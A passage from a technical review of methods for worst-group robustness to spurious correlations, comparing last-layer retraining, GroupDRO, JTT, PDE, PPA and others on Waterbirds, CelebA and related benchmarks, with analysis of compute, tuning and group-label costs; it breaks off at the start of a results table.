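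They also report that worst-group accuracy after retraining closely follows that of ERM at the same balance. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where it fell to 0.35 at one of the five ratios. In the workshop version, the CelebA correlation was above 0.99, so this part of the evidence is less stable. The results on the unmodified benchmarks are easier to interpret: without class balancing in either stage, retraining on held-out data did not improve on ERM by more than one standard deviation on any dataset.

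The 2023 study found a gain because it started from networks that class-balanced sampling had weakened on CelebA and CivilComments, and retrained on the better-balanced validation set on Waterbirds.

This is consistent with the finding that new examples work better than old ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared new and old data, both group-balanced, while Hill and colleagues compared different group balances on new data. Better balance seems to cause the improvement, and new examples help more of it carry over to the test set. Hill and colleagues do not explain how the retrained layer comes to favour the core features, or why ERM learns both kinds of feature.

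### Retraining with fewer group labels

If balance is what matters, a method without group labels needs another way to find minority examples in the held-out data. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), by Shikai Qiu and colleagues (2023), uses the first model's confidence. It trains that model on part of the training set, then retrains the last layer on the rest with weights

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}.$$

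Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct class, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. With γ = 4, an example with $\hat p$ = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one in the same class with $\hat p$ = 0.95. With γ = 0, the method reduces to class upweighting. Like JTT, AFR gives more weight to examples the first model gets wrong, but it uses continuous weights and held-out examples, and does not train a second network.

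LaBonte and colleagues' method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), also needs fewer class labels. Its best version compares the fully trained network with a copy from earlier in training and selects held-out examples on which the two disagree. Finding these disagreements requires no labels, so only the selected examples need them. SELF came close to DFR's worst-group accuracy without group labels for retraining and with less than 3% of the held-out class labels. LaBonte and colleagues do not settle whether disagreement or misclassification is the better selection criterion when both give the same group balance.

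Nguyen and colleagues still use group labels, but fewer of them. Retraining the last layer with only 5% of the validation set's group labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA. For Waterbirds, 5% is about 60 images, about seven of which would show waterbirds on land. These runs needed more tuning than those with the full validation set.

Using GroupDRO for the second stage also improved worst-group accuracy. With the same features and 30% of the training set for retraining, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 78.0% with GroupDRO, 67.0% with reweighting and 64.0% with subsampling. GroupDRO also did best on the other three datasets. Restricting it to the last layer reduced overfitting. On the same 30% of Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached 90.2% when it trained only the last layer and 79.8% when it trained the whole network. The paper's subsampling baseline on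 Waterbirds, 81.1%, is far below DFR's result, but DFR had more minority examples, averaged ten fits and tuned a penalty, so we can't conclude from this gap that GroupDRO is better than DFR.

### When one feature responds to both cues

Retraining the last layer can change the weight of a feature but not what the feature responds to. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for this limit in the task of separating malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin near the lesion, and none of the malignant images do. The researchers added patches to malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group.

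| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but this figure is DFR's accuracy on the group where ERM did worst. After DFR, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose from 64.4% to 77.7%.

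They then examined which features DFR used and found that it had set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. They call this unexpectedly high, but the penalty is designed to produce zeros, and the skin validation set has only 240 images. Their activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction or a single feature, are more informative. Many of the features that DFR discarded responded to patches or image edges, and some that it kept responded only to the lesion. Others that it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. In some images, the patch still influenced DFR's prediction.

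A linear layer can sometimes correct a mixed feature. If one feature measures lesion plus patch and another measures only the patch, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. But if the mixed feature responds to the patch instead of the lesion, it no longer carries information about the lesion, and no weight can restore that information. Mixed features may therefore limit DFR.

The evidence that patches cause errors is weaker. ERM was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so its low accuracy there seems more likely to result from class imbalance than from the patches. After DFR, a patch raised accuracy in both classes, which would be unexpected if the model simply associated patches with benign lesions. The new layer may have learned to distinguish added patches from real ones, since only malignant images had added patches, but Le and colleagues did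 not test this. They caution that their findings may not apply to other datasets and that activation maps can be inaccurate.

Kirichenko and colleagues did not claim that ERM's features are perfect, and one of their experiments shows a similar limit. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The researchers suggest better feature learning as one remedy, but whether robust training in the first stage provides it is a separate question. Another option is to transform the features before fitting the classifier, as in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

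### Adapting large pretrained models

Some pretrained models have features good enough to use without training the earlier layers further. Those layers have not been trained on the training set, so none of it needs to be held back for the last layer. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Its method, PPA, trains only linear classifiers and needs no group labels in the training set.

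1. **Project.** Use CLIP's text encoder to turn the class names into vectors, and stack these as the rows of a matrix $Z$. Remove their directions from every image's features $x$ by computing
$$\Pi x, \qquad \Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z.$$
Train a linear classifier on what remains. It has lost much of the information about the bird, so it relies more on the background.
2. **Probe.** Divide each class into the examples that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Treat the resulting sets as groups, and train a second linear classifier on the full features to predict the group. If $h_g$ is its score for group $g$ and $\hat\pi_g$ is the group's share of the data, the loss is
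$$-\ln \frac{e^{h_g + \tau \ln \hat\pi_g}}{\sum_{g'} e^{h_{g'} + \tau \ln \hat\pi_{g'}}}.$$
3. **Aggregate.** Add up the weight vectors of the groups in each class to get an ordinary classifier.

The term $\tau \ln \hat\pi_g$ corrects for group size. With τ = 1 and the true Waterbirds groups, it is 4.1 higher for landbirds on land than for waterbirds on land. Because training adds this term to the scores $h_g$, the scores themselves do not have to reflect that one group is more common. The final classifier leaves the term out.

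Zhu and colleagues compared PPA with other methods on two sizes of CLIP. In the table, ERM refers to a linear classifier on the same frozen features, and all figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Training group labels? | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| AFR | No | 48.4% | 53.4% | 73.4% | 70.0% |
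| JTT | No | 61.7% | 60.2% | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| PPA | No | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| DFR | Yes | 73.2% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 75.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% |

The gap between ERM and PPA on the smaller model is strong evidence for the original claim about features and weights. Both use the same frozen features, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 7.9% with ERM's weights and 84.3% with PPA's. On the larger model, DFR and GroupDRO do better than PPA on Waterbirds, though not on CelebA.

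The correction for group size contributes most to PPA's worst-group accuracy. With the ResNet-50, removing the correction lowered that accuracy to 54.4% on Waterbirds and 29.4% on CelebA, while removing the projection lowered it to 81.6% and 70.0%. True group labels would have raised full PPA's accuracy only to 86.8% and 91.5%, so the inferred groups are good enough for this purpose, even though fewer than half of the Waterbirds examples that PPA flags belong to the worst group.

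The theory behind the last step is less convincing. Zhu and colleagues present the final classifier as optimal for the error averaged equally over groups. But the optimal classifier would add the likelihoods of the groups in each class, whereas adding the weights adds the groups' scores, which amounts to multiplying their likelihoods. Suppose an image has likelihoods of 8 and 0.1 under the two landbird groups and 1 and 1 under the two waterbird groups. Adding gives 8.1 for landbird and 2 for waterbird, so the image is classified as a landbird, but multiplying gives 0.8 and 1, so it is classified as a waterbird. Adding the weights is therefore an approximation, though it works well in these experiments.

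PPA still needs group labels for validation, because Zhu and colleagues choose the model by worst-group validation accuracy on the datasets in the table. They report that PPA trains less than 0.01% of the parameters, but their figures for the smaller model (4,096 out of 25.6 million) give 0.016%.

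## What do the methods cost in computing, tuning and labels?

The amount of computing a method needs depends on how many examples each run processes and how many runs it takes to find good settings. Someone also has to label examples by group, either to train the model or to choose those settings.

### Time per epoch and time per run

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured the running time of an epoch, averaged over the four benchmarks. It was 39 minutes for both ERM and GroupDRO, 33 for group-balanced sampling, 74 for JTT and 5 for group subsampling. They conclude that subsampling is seven times faster than GroupDRO.

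That comparison is per epoch, but the methods need different numbers of epochs. Multiplying the epochs in their best runs by the examples per epoch gives the following totals, in thousands of examples.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1,234 | 6,478 | 948 | 753 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 14 | 1,009 | 412 | 807 |
| Group subsampling | 39 | 45 | 51 | 163 |
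| GroupDRO | 29 | 2,507 | 1,113 | 1,130 |

GroupDRO processed 55 times as many examples as subsampling on CelebA, 22 times as many on MultiNLI and 7 times as many on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, subsampling processed about a third more examples than GroupDRO, because its best model came after 175 short epochs, compared with six full epochs for GroupDRO.

### Is PDE ten times faster?

Deng and colleagues claim that PDE is up to ten times faster than earlier methods. They measured speed by the number of epochs until the best checkpoint, with one epoch equal to a pass over the full training set.

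| Dataset | GroupDRO | PDE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92 | 8.9 | 10 |
| CelebA | 23.7 | 0.7 | 34 |
| CivilComments | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

PDE's tenfold speedup over GroupDRO applies to one dataset, with GroupDRO at its default settings. Much of the speedup comes from the learning rate, which was 1,000 times higher for PDE on both image datasets. On CivilComments, both methods used the same rate, and PDE was only 1.6 times faster. When GroupDRO used PDE's learning rate and weight decay on Waterbirds, it reached its best checkpoint after 15 epochs, which makes PDE 1.7 times faster. But GroupDRO lost about nine points of worst-group accuracy at that rate, so PDE's ability to train quickly is a real advantage.

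Batch size also affects how many epochs a method needs. In the search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, GroupDRO had the same learning rate and weight decay as in Deng and colleagues' default run, but batches of 4 images instead of 64. It reached its best model after 6 epochs instead of 92, with a similar worst-group accuracy. The number of parameter updates was almost the same, about 7,200 with the small batches and 6,900 with the large ones. At this learning rate, GroupDRO seems to need roughly 7,000 updates, and the batch size determines how many images that takes. The run with small batches is not 15 times faster, though, because graphics processors handle large batches more efficiently.

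### A budget for Waterbirds

The next table shows how many images each method processes on Waterbirds, based on epoch counts from the papers. The last column covers the whole run, because the best checkpoint can be identified only after training has continued past it.

| Method | Training schedule | Images to best checkpoint | Images in whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group subsampling | 360 epochs of 224 images, best after 175 | 39,000 | 81,000 |
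| PDE | 300 short epochs, best after 8.9 full passes | 43,000 | 81,000 |
| GroupDRO | 300 epochs, best after 92 | 441,000 | 1,439,000 |
| ERM | 100 epochs, no early stopping | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| DFR | ERM, then one pass over the validation set | 481,000 | 481,000 |
| JTT | 60 epochs, then up to 300 on the enlarged set | – | up to 9,359,000 |

The schedules come from different studies, so only the large differences mean much. The full-run estimate for GroupDRO assumes the 300-epoch limit that Liu and colleagues set for Waterbirds, and the one for PDE assumes that training ends where Deng and colleagues' published curves do. PDE takes about as much computing as subsampling, its first stage.

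JTT takes a lot of computing because it copies the examples in its error set. With 257 images in the error set and 100 copies of each, the second training set has about 30,200 images, so each epoch is 6.3 times as long as an ordinary one. By the same calculation, epochs are about 5 times as long on CelebA, 2.5 times on MultiNLI and 1.6 times on CivilComments. Multiplying the loss on the 257 images by 100 would give the same objective without lengthening the epochs, and would limit the whole run to about 1.7 million images processed. But it would make the gradients noisier, so the settings might need retuning.

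### When the second stage is nearly free

DFR's second stage passes the 1,199 validation images through the network once. For someone who already has an ERM model, DFR adds about 0.25% to the number of images processed. Once the features were available, Kirichenko and colleagues could retrain the last layer in minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images from a version of ImageNet with altered textures.

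An existing ERM model helps JTT much less, because it can replace only the identification run, which accounts for 3% of the maximum in the table. Even that requires a checkpoint saved before the network had fitted most of the training set.

The gap in computing widens when the search for settings is included. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran each method 250 times on Waterbirds, for 360 epochs per run, which comes to about 432 million images for GroupDRO and 20 million for group subsampling. Subsampling's short epochs therefore save a lot of computing in the search, even though they save none in the best Waterbirds run. DFR can reuse the stored features for each of the seven penalty strengths that Kirichenko and colleagues tried. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets.

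### How hard are the methods to tune?

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues count four settings for ERM and the balancing methods: learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch. JTT adds two to these four. GroupDRO adds one, the step size for the group weights, but they fixed its value and searched only the other four.

The table compares the methods on two measures of sensitivity, both averaged over the four benchmarks. The spread is the difference in worst-group test accuracy between the highest and lowest of a method's five best combinations of settings. The last column gives the accuracy lost when the researchers allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping.

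| Method | Settings | Spread among five best | Loss with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4 | 3.6 points | 9.4 points |
| Class-balanced sampling | 4 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 4 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| JTT | 6 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 4 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GroupDRO | 5 | 1.5 | 10.3 |

The three methods that use group labels have the smallest spreads. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues infer that searching fewer than 50 combinations would still find good settings for them. This is plausible, but the spread covers only the top tenth of combinations, so it does not show how badly a typical combination performs. For example, the best settings for group-balanced sampling perform similarly, but the method loses 12 points without regularisation.

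Part of each loss in the last column may come from choosing among fewer combinations. The search drew weight decay from five values, so only about ten of the 50 combinations would have had the weakest one. The smaller choice could explain much of the 1.5 points that group subsampling lost, but hardly the 12 points that group-balanced sampling lost. Group subsampling is therefore the safest of these methods for someone who can run only a few trials.

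On CelebA, repeated runs of JTT with its best settings had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, more than the 5.8 points that separated its five best combinations of settings. When Liu and colleagues varied the length of JTT's first run on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and dropped on either side.

DFR has one setting to tune in its second stage, and on Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy varied less with the first-stage settings than ERM's did. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds in eight configurations, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy after DFR ranged from 85.6% to 88.3% across four configurations.

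PDE has the most settings to tune, the usual four plus four of its own. Its short runs make a search practical, but no study has used the same kind of search to measure how sensitive PDE is to these settings.

### Group labels for fitting

GroupDRO and group-balanced sampling need a group label for every training example (4,795 on Waterbirds and 162,770 on CelebA). Subsampling can use fewer. On Waterbirds, someone has to check the backgrounds of all 1,113 waterbirds to find the 56 on land. Checking about 1,100 landbirds in random order should then turn up 56 on water, for a total of about 2,200 labels. The same procedure on CelebA takes about 27,000 labels, or 17% of the training set, because almost all the searching is for blond men. PDE's first stage needs the same labels as subsampling.

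JTT and DFR need less labelling because they use group labels only from the validation set. The standard validation sets are 2.5 to 8 times smaller than the training sets.

### Group labels for choosing settings

Validation group labels matter because average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure lost 34 and 53 points on the same datasets, and CVaR DRO lost 14 and 28. Tuning by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, conditions under which reweighting loses its effect.

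Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that average worst-group accuracy across the four benchmarks fell by a similar amount for methods that use group labels in training.

| Method | Group labels in training? | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
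| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

They conclude that group labels are more important for choosing a model than for training it. ERM chosen with validation labels beats every method chosen without them, including GroupDRO. But the situation in the lower three rows is unlikely, since anyone with group labels for the training set could hold some back for validation. The comparison also assumes that the only alternative to choosing by worst-group accuracy is choosing by average accuracy, when there are better alternatives than average accuracy.

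Kirichenko and colleagues argue that if a group-labelled validation set is necessary anyway, it should be used to fit the model as well as to tune it. DFR does this with the labels that JTT uses only for tuning.

### How large must the validation set be?

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on random fractions of the validation set.

| Validation data used | Waterbirds images | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
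|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 240 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 119 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 60 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the usual labels was enough on both Waterbirds and CelebA. At one twentieth, the figures show a drop on Waterbirds, although the caption to these results attributes it to CelebA.

Sampling error makes the drop on Waterbirds unsurprising. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $A$ and the validation set has $n$ examples of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

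$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 3 points with the 133 waterbirds on land in the full validation set, 10 points with the 13 in a tenth of the set, and 14 points with the seven in a twentieth. Comparing models on the same images cancels some of this error, but seven images are still too few to separate good settings from mediocre ones. A twentieth of CelebA's validation set has only about nine blond men, so sample size doesn't explain why its result is stable. The result is 81.1% at three sizes, which suggests that the same settings were chosen each time, perhaps because the search included few alternatives.

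The standard Waterbirds validation set also has unusually many minority examples. With the proportions of the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, as few as in the one-tenth experiment. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* criticises earlier evaluations for making tuning artificially easy, and keeps the spurious correlation in its own validation data to imitate medical and other safety-critical uses where data is scarce. With so few minority examples, tuning and model selection became unreliable.

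It also tested spectral relevance analysis, a less laborious way to get group labels. This method computes a heat map of the image regions behind each prediction and clusters the maps, so that a person can label whole clusters at once. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the group sizes were very unequal, even though labels matter most for small groups.

### Choosing settings without group labels

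When validation data has no group labels, the simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested it on six datasets as a rule for when to stop training, comparing the worst-group accuracy at the chosen stopping point with the highest the same run achieved. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average, compared with 2.7 for the best unweighted mean of the class accuracies and 15.0 for the best overall accuracy. When they also used worst-class accuracy to choose the other settings, the average loss from not having validation group labels was still below two points.

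Much of the drop that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured may therefore come from the selection criterion rather than the missing labels. When LaBonte and colleagues chose a balancing method, worst-class and worst-group accuracy led to the same choice on all three datasets, which also suggests this.

The averages hide some variation, however. On CelebA, stopping by worst-class accuracy lost 5.0 points, with a standard deviation of 6.3 across models. The reason is visible in the definition. The accuracy of class $y$ is

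$$A_y = \sum_{g \in y} \frac{n_g}{n_y}\, A_g,$$

so a small group has little influence on it. If accuracy on waterbirds on land falls by 20 points, the accuracy of the waterbird class falls by 10 on the standard validation set, where half the waterbirds are on land. The same fall for blond men in CelebA lowers the accuracy of the blond class by 1.2 points. For neutral sentence pairs with a negation word in MultiNLI, which was not among the six datasets, the change is only 0.6 points. Worst-class accuracy works best when the worst group is a large part of its class, or when the whole class is difficult because it is rare.

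LaBonte and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler method. They trained a network with class-balanced sampling on 95% of the training data, then retrained the last layer on the other 5%, again with balanced classes. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data, with no extra examples or labels for training and almost no extra computing. When they retrained on the whole held-out set, worst-group accuracy reached an average of 94% of DFR's with class balancing and 76% without it. Some of the gain came from repairing networks that class-balanced sampling had damaged, so the gain would be smaller for a well-regularised model.

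For the version of POTER without group labels, Jo and colleagues chose the settings by mean validation accuracy and lost only 1.6 points on Waterbirds. JTT collapsed when its settings were chosen by average accuracy, but the two papers may have calculated the average differently. In a plain mean over the Waterbirds validation images, birds on the wrong background count for half. If Liu and colleagues weighted the groups by their training proportions, as they did for their test results, those birds counted for only 5%. Jo and colleagues limit their result to validation data that resemble the test data, a condition that most people without group labels could not check.

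## Which method gives the best worst-group accuracy?

Settings and stopping points affect worst-group accuracy so much that a comparison is only fair if every method gets the same amount of tuning. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried the same number of combinations of settings for each of seven methods on all four benchmarks, and chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy of each method's best combination, with the standard deviation over five runs.

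| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
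| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

No method comes first everywhere. GroupDRO leads on CelebA and MultiNLI, group subsampling on Waterbirds and group-balanced sampling on CivilComments.

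Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the differences with an Alexander-Govern test, which tests whether several means are equal without assuming equal variances. They tested the methods with and without training group labels separately, at a 5% significance level. Among the methods with labels, the only significant difference was GroupDRO's lead on MultiNLI, which also accounts for its top average. Among the methods without labels, the only significant difference was on CivilComments, and they attribute it to class subsampling. But the test does not identify which method differs from the rest, and ERM also trails JTT and class-balanced sampling on CivilComments by about six points, which is more than run-to-run variation can explain.

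They did not test the labelled methods against ERM, but the published deviations allow a rough check. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over five runs each, the difference between their means has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{5}}.$$

Group subsampling beats ERM's worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on CelebA (3.0 standard errors), 3.6 on Waterbirds (5.4), 1.3 on MultiNLI (2.0) and 10.5 on CivilComments (9.6). These standard errors don't include variation from the random search. On MultiNLI, class subsampling is almost the same method as ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower, so differences below about three points in this table mean little. Group labels therefore give clear gains on CelebA and CivilComments and a smaller one on Waterbirds.

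### The results for PDE

Deng and colleagues compare PDE with eight alternatives on three datasets. They ran four of the nine methods themselves and took the other results from earlier papers. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Figures | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Own runs | 70.0 / 97.1 | 45.0 / 94.8 | 58.2 / 92.2 |
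| Learning from Failure | Copied | 78.0 / 91.2 | 77.2 / 85.1 | 58.8 / 92.5 |
| EIIL | Copied | 77.2 / 96.5 | 81.7 / 85.7 | 67.0 / 90.5 |
| JTT | Copied | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
| Group subsampling | Own runs | 86.9 / 89.2 | 86.1 / 91.3 | 64.7 / 83.7 |
| DFR on training data | Copied | 90.2 / 97.0 | 80.7 / 90.6 | 58.0 / 92.0 |
| DFR on validation data | Copied | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
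| GroupDRO | Own runs | 86.7 / 93.2 | 86.3 / 92.9 | 69.4 / 89.6 |
| PDE | Own runs | 90.3 / 92.4 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 71.5 / 86.3 |

PDE has the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, and DFR on validation data has the highest on Waterbirds. According to the abstract, PDE improves on the state of the art by an average of 2.8%. Based on the table's figures, PDE leads GroupDRO by an average of 3.5 points and DFR on validation data by 0.5.

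Data augmentation makes the comparison with GroupDRO uneven, because PDE used it and GroupDRO did not. Without augmentation, PDE's lead on Waterbirds shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.2. Adding augmentation to GroupDRO lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 85.7% but raised its average accuracy from 93.2% to 96.6%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the random changes to the images make it harder for GroupDRO to converge at its very small learning rate.

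PDE's largest lead over GroupDRO, 4.7 points on CelebA, is also less certain than its standard deviation of 0.4 suggests. If blond men are the worst group for both methods, the lead amounts to eight or nine of the 180 test photographs of blond men. With so few photographs, each accuracy has a sampling error of 2.1 to 2.6 points, which repeated runs on the same photographs cannot measure.

All the robust methods have lower average accuracy than ERM in the same table. PDE is 4.7 points lower on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 5.9 on CivilComments. On the same datasets, GroupDRO is 3.9, 1.9 and 2.6 points lower, and group subsampling is 7.9, 3.5 and 8.5 points lower. On CivilComments, PDE's worst-group accuracy is 2.1 points above GroupDRO's, but its average accuracy is 3.3 points below.

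Some loss of average accuracy is expected, because the background helps predict the label under the training set's group proportions. But on Waterbirds, DFR on training data matched PDE's worst-group accuracy while losing only 0.1 points of average accuracy. It did much worse on the other two datasets.

### Why the same method scores differently

Worst-group accuracies for the same method vary widely between papers. The table lists results from six studies, with Waterbirds first and CelebA second. A cell is empty if the study did not run the method itself or if there is no comparable figure.

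| Study | ERM | Group-balanced sampling | GroupDRO | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 / 47.8 | 88.0 / 83.3 | 91.4 / 88.9 | | |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 / 47.2 | | | 86.7 / 81.1 | |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 / 46.9 | | | | 92.9 / 88.3 |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 / 79.7 | 87.6 / 84.3 | 87.1 / 86.9 | 85.6 / 75.6 | |
| Deng and colleagues | 70.0 / 45.0 | | 86.7 / 86.3 | | |
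| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1 / 78.7 | 88.1 / 88.6 | 85.7 / 89.4 | 83.1 / 81.5 | 90.6 / 89.1 |

ERM's worst-group accuracy varies most, by 22 points on Waterbirds and 35 on CelebA, while GroupDRO's varies by only 6 and 3. A method's published gain over ERM therefore depends more on how well the researchers tuned ERM than on the method.

On CelebA, the best ERM model in the search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 45% to 48% in older papers. It used a weight decay of 0.1, 1,000 times the usual value, and stopped after about 40 epochs. Strong weight decay cannot fully explain the difference, because Sagawa and colleagues used the same value and measured 37.8%. Model selection probably matters more. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy, ERM lost an average of 15.6 points per dataset, or about 62 points across the four.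 That total could include a drop of 32 to 35 points on CelebA, although they do not report the loss for each dataset.

The higher figure may also reflect a different trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy. The ERM model with 78.7% in the study by Joshi and colleagues had an average accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 94.8% for the one Deng and colleagues trained. That is lower than the 85% from answering "not blond" for every photograph, so selecting an ERM model by its worst-group accuracy can produce one with little practical value. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues do not report average accuracies, so it is unclear whether the same trade-off applies to their ERM model. It did not occur on Waterbirds, where the ERM model of Joshi and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 80.1% and an average of 97.8%.

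The adjustment for group size seems to explain most of the difference between 91.4% and about 87% for GroupDRO on Waterbirds. Without it, Sagawa and colleagues measured 84.6% with strong weight decay and 86.0% with early stopping, close to the later results. Neither Youbi Idrissi and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues list the adjustment among GroupDRO's settings. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since the five runs by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

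Comparisons within each study show which differences between methods hold up.

- Methods that fit the model with group labels beat ERM on both image datasets in every study. The size of the gain is unstable, and for GroupDRO on Waterbirds it ranges from 1.6 to 27.7 points.
- JTT trails the methods with training group labels on both datasets, most clearly on CelebA. Its lead over ERM disappears on Waterbirds and reverses on CelebA in the study by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, but remains at about three points in the one by Joshi and colleagues.
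- GroupDRO's lead over group-balanced sampling on Waterbirds does not hold up. It was 3.4 points in the original study, but group-balanced sampling was ahead by 0.5 and 2.4 points in the later ones. On CelebA, GroupDRO stayed ahead, by 5.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points.

These studies are not fully independent. Joshi and colleagues report the same JTT figures as the earlier SPARE paper, which shares two authors with theirs. They also report the same PDE figures for Waterbirds and CelebA as Deng and colleagues, down to the standard deviations, so these figures do not independently confirm PDE's lead on CelebA.

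### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues' main contribution is testing the methods on harder datasets. They trained over 5,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, reran the best three with three random seeds and reported the best average. Two of the researchers also worked on PDE.

Besides UrbanCars, they used two datasets of their own. SpuCoAnimals has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs), and each class has a usual background that appears in about 95% of its training images. SpuCoSun has four classes of place, such as residential and recreational areas, and an image generator added an object, such as fruit or a ball, to each picture. Each class has a usual object that appears in 98.5% of its images. The rest contain the usual objects of the other three classes, which gives 16 groups. The networks for these two datasets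 started from CLIP's weights, because networks pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the images.

The table again gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. SSA (Spread Spurious Attribute) trains a model on group-labelled validation data to predict the group of each training example, then uses the predicted groups for robust training.

| Method | UrbanCars (8 groups, 2 classes) | SpuCoAnimals (8 groups, 4 classes) | SpuCoSun (16 groups, 4 classes) |
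|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.8 / 96.4 | 39.0 / 75.8 | 29.3 / 96.0 |
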